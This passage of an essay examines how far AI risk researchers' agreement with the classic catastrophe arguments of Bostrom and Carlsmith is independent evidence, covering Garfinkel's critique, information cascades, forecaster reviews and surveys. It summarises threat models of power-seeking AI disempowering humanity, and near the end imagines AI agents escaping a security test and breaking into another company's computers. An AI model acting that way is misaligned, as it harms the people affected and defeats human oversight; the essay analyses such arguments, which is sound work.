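Another commenter objected that every field rejects and rethinks some of its arguments, so this counts against AI safety only if it happened more than it would in an important field. Ngo answered that he had found more change than he expected, which lowered his opinion of the original arguments from something like "absolutely incredible" to "very very good". Both have a point. The changes should lower a person's confidence only if such changes are more common in fields whose concern is mistaken. If three in five important fields revise their arguments this much and four in five unimportant ones do, the likelihood ratio is 0.75, which would lower someone's confidence from 80% to 75%.

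The changes to the argument are some evidence that the researchers are independent. People who learned Bostrom's argument noticed that it needed a sudden jump in AI capabilities, doubted the jump and said so. They could therefore reject a step in an argument they had inherited, but it is less clear that they could have rejected its conclusion. Readers who found the jump implausible and had no other reason for concern probably left the field, so those who remained would be the ones who had found a new reason.

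We could tell scrutiny from attachment to the conclusion by checking how people's estimates changed. Suppose a researcher thinks a jump is 50% likely, and that the chance of catastrophe is 20% with a jump and 4% without one. Her overall estimate of catastrophe is then 12%. If she comes to think a jump is only 10% likely, that estimate should fall to about 6%. She may still reasonably work on the problem. But if she stays at 12%, she must have found a new reason to nearly triple the risk without a jump, and she should be able to name it. Neither Adamczewski nor Ngo collected such estimates.

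Ngo also revised his view of the six arguments. In a later note on the post, he writes that he now regards most of them as facets of one core argument and no longer considers another an AI safety problem. Arguments, like people, can depend on one another, and someone who counted six separate reasons in 2019 would mostly have been counting versions of the same argument.

### A critic from inside

Ben Garfinkel's case provides the missing estimate for one person. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) is an interview with him for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. Garfinkel was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. He had become interested in AI risk after reading *Superintelligence*, which he found quite convincing. After examining the argument closely, he thought an existential accident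 with AI was roughly ten times less likely than he had before.

He objected, as others had, to the assumption of a sudden jump. He also doubted that developers would make a system highly capable first and work on its goals afterwards. A robot that cleans a house by minimising dust would throw out dusty valuables and tear open the sofa cushions. Nobody would sell such a robot, so developers can't make a useful cleaning robot until they find a way to give it roughly the right goals.

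Third, he objected to the inference that advanced AI will probably seek power because most possible goals would give it a reason to. He remarked that most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, but engineers don't pick designs at random. We need to know whether the process that produces AI systems tends to produce harmless ones.

Garfinkel left open the possibility that the risk was real. He compared himself to someone who finds a doubtful assumption and some missing steps in a published proof, which leaves the theorem unproved but possibly true. He still thought AI safety was among the best things to work on for the long-term future, and that society spent far too little on it.

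His explanation of why the flaws had survived is a bigger problem for anyone who treats the number of people who agree as evidence. Many people he knew had become concerned through *Superintelligence*, Yudkowsky's essays or writings derived from them. He could name only a few people who had criticized the book in detail, mainly Grace, the economist Robin Hanson and the researcher Brian Tomasik, and their criticisms had received surprisingly little attention. He thought people who noticed a gap often assumed that someone more expert had filled it in a private document. They also assumed that somebody must have vetted the arguments, because others accepted them.

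Howie Lempel, who interviewed him, called this an *information cascade*, in which people set aside their own doubts because others seem convinced, which makes the next person more likely to do the same. Suppose each reader independently has a 50% chance of noticing that an argument is flawed, but keeps quiet about any doubts once three people have endorsed it. If the first three endorse it, the next seventeen will too. The twenty endorsements together have a likelihood ratio of 8, because the last seventeen add nothing, whereas twenty independent checks would have a ratio of about a million.

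Lempel's experience supports the suspicion that readers were unlikely to notice flaws in the argument. When he read Garfinkel's work, he couldn't understand how he had missed some of them before. One reason, Garfinkel suggested, is that flaws can be hard to identify even in a short argument with an obviously false conclusion, such as Zeno's ancient argument that motion is impossible. Garfinkel thought nobody could say clearly what was wrong with it until about 1900, when mathematicians had the right concepts. Flaws in an argument about "intelligence" and "goals", whose conclusion isn't obviously false, could stay hidden for a long time.

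All this describes the field in 2020. Garfinkel wanted people to write out the newer arguments at length, and Carlsmith did so a year later. Philosophers such as Thorstad have since published criticism of instrumental convergence. Nine of the people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* in 2024 worried that the field relied too heavily on certain theoretical arguments. A researcher who accepts the case today has had a better chance of encountering the main objections than one who accepted it in 2015.

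### What other people made of Carlsmith's premises

Open Philanthropy asked for reviews of Carlsmith's report before he finished it. Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) lists twelve, including later additions. The reviewers include Garfinkel, Thorstad, Kokotajlo, the philosopher of physics David Wallace, an anonymous academic computer scientist, and Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An economist also reviewed the report but declined to make the review public in the same format. The reviewers were more varied than one author's admirers would be, and they included some of the sharpest critics of the case.

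Two of the reviewers objected to the six-premise structure. Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) praises the report as clear and well reasoned but calls its 5% estimate much too low. The forecaster Eli Lifland shared Soares's worry about the structure in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2022). Carlsmith lists what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, but Lifland thinks it may be better to ask what must go right for catastrophe to become very unlikely. He thinks Carlsmith's framing may lead Carlsmith, his reviewers and his readers to underestimate the risk.

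Small errors compound when people multiply probabilities. Six premises at 90% each give a combined probability of 53%, but at 80% each they give 26%. If a list of necessary steps makes people slightly too doubtful of each one, everyone who fills in the list will make the same kind of mistake, however independently they judge the premises. Soares and Lifland could point this out because they did more than re-derive the argument as given.

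In 2023 Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked 21 *superforecasters*, people with unusually accurate records on short-range questions, to review the report and answer almost the same survey. Open Philanthropy also paid for this work. The superforecasters' aggregated medians were much lower than Carlsmith's figures.

| | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 4: power-seeking by deployed systems does over $1 trillion of harm | 65% | 25% |
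| Premise 5: this leaves nearly all of humanity permanently powerless | 40% | 5% |
| Premise 6: that outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six premises | 5% | 1% |

The largest proportional gap among these three premises is on the fifth, where Carlsmith's figure is eight times the superforecasters'. The superforecasters' three later figures multiply to 0.5%, less than the 1% they gave for all six premises. That can happen because each figure is the median of a different set of answers. When Good Judgment asked the same people how likely a catastrophe from out-of-control AI was by 2200 if human-level AI arrives by 2070, they said 6%. The later date and the different wording may both have contributed to the higher figure.

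The superforecasters were commissioned to review Carlsmith's report, so even those who found it far-fetched had a reason to finish it. This makes them a fairly good test of how much selection matters. Most seem to have found the case much weaker than Carlsmith did, which suggests that near-unanimous concern among volunteers owes a good deal to who volunteers. Their response is weaker evidence that the argument is flawed, because superforecasters do well on ordinary questions partly by doubting that anything dramatic will happen. They might have given similar answers to a sound argument for an unprecedented event. Carlsmith moved slightly toward their view.

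Some forecasters with good records also have ties to the field. Samotsvety, another successful forecasting group, recruited some members through social connections, which it says tilted it towards effective altruism. Most of its members had at least skimmed Carlsmith's report, and they discussed it section by section at weekly meetings. An outsider should therefore give the group's opinion considerably less weight as evidence independent of Carlsmith's.

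*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) describes a larger tournament, held in 2022, in which the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts knew more about their subjects but also had more acquaintances in common, and the tournament can't separate the effects of these two differences on the forecasts.

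### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the tournament, tried to find out why people disagreed so much about AI. It recruited eleven people who were concerned about AI risk and eleven sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for *cruxes*, events by 2030 that would change their minds about an AI catastrophe by 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

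The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Even that fall was partly due to outside events. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of the attention AI risk had received from policymakers and the public since the release of the language model GPT-4.

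Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so this disagreement doesn't fit the complaint that critics simply miss the point. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others, and they were readier to trust an argument with several theoretical steps. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm by causing extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned participants gave 40%.

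This re-examination produced little new evidence by Barnett's standard, because anyone who knew a participant's group could have predicted their final opinion. The organisers had picked people who disagreed strongly, so we can't infer from the result how a newcomer would respond to the same material. But many established AI risk researchers resemble the concerned group, and if one of them reports re-examining the whole argument and still agreeing with it, that should hardly change an outsider's opinion.

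One crux that both groups found highly informative was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. The organisers think this is probably because people expect trusted peers to change their minds only in response to surprising news, rather than because they want to conform. It is sensible for each person to treat peers' changes of mind as evidence, but it means that when an outsider sees ten researchers change their minds in the same year, nine of them may have been responding partly to the first.

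Open Philanthropy funded this study too, and its staff helped find the concerned participants. It had employed Carlsmith and Cotra, and it commissioned the reviews of Carlsmith's report. It deserves credit for paying for criticism of its own staff's work, but much of what we know about the independence of AI risk opinion depends on one funder's choice of questions and participants.

Some critics reject the questions altogether. AlgorithmWatch is a non-profit that studies the social effects of automated systems. Its *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that people start by speculating that superintelligence may arrive and end by treating it as a fixed constraint on policy, even though policy could promote or prevent it. It also says that numerical estimates give a false impression of rigour. The first complaint fits Carlsmith poorly, since he gives his first premise only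 65%. The second has more force, because his own estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. People who object to tables of probabilities are unlikely to agree to fill one in, so even a varied panel of reviewers can miss this objection.

### Newer surveys

Many AI experts have never studied the argument, and studies of AI risk researchers can't show what those experts think of it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though 43% thought people generally overstate those risks. Only 21% said they knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

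Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. The correlation was weak, at −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. Scepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, if people who find the subject implausible don't read about it. About a tenth of the respondents were AI safety researchers, who would naturally be both familiar with the idea and worried. Most of these researchers came from a fellowship to which Field also belonged.

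Field also gave each participant a short text to read. Some received a warning about AI from a well-known researcher or writer, and others a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the effect was too small to distinguish from chance, and people who read very different texts responded similarly. A text that takes less than five minutes to read is a poor substitute for Bostrom's book, and 24 of the 111 participants dropped out before the last third of the survey. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that AI experts accept the case as soon as they hear it.

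One of Field's figures suggests that part of the case for AI risk can occur to people who didn't learn it from the usual sources. 51% of respondents agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% of respondents held this view although they had at most heard the name "instrumental convergence". They may have worked the idea out alone, or absorbed it from films, news and colleagues. Interviews could show which, and those who had worked it out alone would be the closest we have to independent witnesses for that step of the argument.

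About 10% of the 1,090 people Field contacted replied, and he acknowledges that those already interested in AI safety may have been more willing to reply. People invited to a meeting about existential risk are an even more selected group. In February 2026 the organisers of one such meeting, the Summit on Existential Security, surveyed its participants. The 59 who agreed to have their answers published gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with estimates ranging from 5% to 95%.

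A range this wide shows that they were not all repeating one person's number, but they could still share an error. If everyone there had learned to give twice the probability they should, the corrected answers would still range from 2.5% to 47.5%.

In an online discussion of the survey, one commenter complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular circle, given them essays by its central figures, and then presented the results as the view of the field's leaders. An organiser agreed that the group was selected, but replied that many participants had thought about these questions long before and had probably answered before reading most of the essays.

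The participants' priorities suggest that people are still revising what they inherited. They leaned slightly towards spending less on the danger that misaligned AI takes power, which is the subject of the classic argument, and 73% wanted more spent on the danger that people use AI to take power. The forum post *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human…* describes a similar shift among longtermists, who give great weight to the far future. It suggests that alignment may look more promising than it used to and that people worry more about American government, but also that the causes may be partly sociological. Its author is unsure how much to conclude from the change. As with the shift of 2019, moving away from the original argument is a sign of independence from the people who first made it, but an outsider can't rule out that those who moved influenced one another.

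### Evidence from AI systems, and a letter

In 2015, researchers had to imagine how capable AI agents would behave, but now they can study real ones. Suppose agents escaped from a security test and broke into another company's computers, and investigators then published a report on what the agents had been trying to do.

Someone could learn from this evidence without having read Bostrom. It would bear on whether developers can control what their systems pursue and whether those systems will do harm in pursuing it, but much less on whether people would fail to contain such systems permanently. A researcher who became more confident of Carlsmith's fourth premise because of it would have evidence that did not come from the source.

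But researchers would all have the same new evidence, like Dietrich and List's jurors. If the report doubled the odds that the fourth premise is true, an outsider who had read it should double the odds once, and not again for each of a hundred researchers who said the incident had worried them. The old texts might also influence how researchers interpret the incident. People who learned about AI from Yudkowsky may see the beginnings of power-seeking where a computer security specialist sees a badly isolated test.

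Predictions could separate the two influences. A researcher who had written down in 2024 what agents would and wouldn't do in such tests could show that the argument had led to accurate expectations. A researcher who decided only afterwards that such an incident confirmed the argument might have drawn the same conclusion from a year without incidents.

Public statements are even harder to interpret. "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026, endorses a policy. Before counting its signatures as support for the AI catastrophe case, an outsider would want to know how many people the organisers approached and how many declined, which signatories had examined the argument and from whom they had learned it, and whether they signed before or after seeing the other names.

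Even with complete answers, supporting a policy would not be the same as accepting a particular argument for it. A person may sign because of cyberattacks, unemployment or the concentration of power, while doubting that AI will ever disempower humanity. Others may accept the whole catastrophe case but refuse to sign because they think the policy won't work. Several sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study regarded a risk of about 1% as alarmingly high, and one thought it called for the same policies as a 25% risk. Suppose that half of the people approached accept the catastrophe case, and that 60% of those who accept it sign, compared with 40% of those who don't. A signature then raises the probability that someone accepts the case only from 50% to 60%, and how much evidence that acceptance provides is a separate question.

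### Reporting opinions so that others can count them

Clarke proposed that people say where their estimates come from. One person might say they put their own numbers into Cotra's model after half an hour's thought and got 2030, but haven't decided whether they accept its assumptions. Another might say they defer to Cotra because she seems to have thought about it most. A third might admit that they have no view and don't know whom to trust. An outsider would learn more from any of these than from a bare "2040", and could avoid counting Cotra's view more than once.

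Researchers could do the same for the AI catastrophe case, premise by premise. An engineer might report an independent impression of how hard it is to control a system's objectives, and add that her view of how governments would respond comes from Carlsmith. She would also give an overall estimate that takes other people's views into account. The overall estimate is the better guide for her own decisions, since it uses more information. Independent impressions are more useful to an outsider combining many people's opinions, because each person's overall estimate already includes some of the others' views.

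Keeping the two kinds of estimate separate is hard. A commenter under Clarke's post warns that they become mixed over time, and another reports that people often don't answer when asked whom they defer to. The word "defer" is also ambiguous. Some people use it to mean adopting another person's probability, and others to mean moving part of the way towards it, so researchers would do better to state both estimates than to say only that they deferred.

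One commenter proposes measuring how people respond to others' opinions. An experimenter would ask for a person's estimate, reveal someone else's and ask again, then compare the change with an ideal rule in which the person multiplies their own odds by the other's. For example, someone at 33% (odds of 1 to 2) who hears an expert say 80% (4 to 1) should move to 67% (2 to 1). The commenter limits the rule to people who have no earlier evidence about the claim. That condition matters a lot for AI risk, because if the first person had got their 33% from the expert's book, multiplying would count the expert twice. Experimenters would have to ask about previous reading first, or use obscure claims about AI that participants had never encountered.

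The easiest improvement is to record estimates before people talk. The organisers of the 2026 summit could only guess how many participants had answered before reading the essays. If they asked everyone for an estimate and its main sources at registration, then asked again at the end, they could see how much of the group's agreement the meeting had produced.
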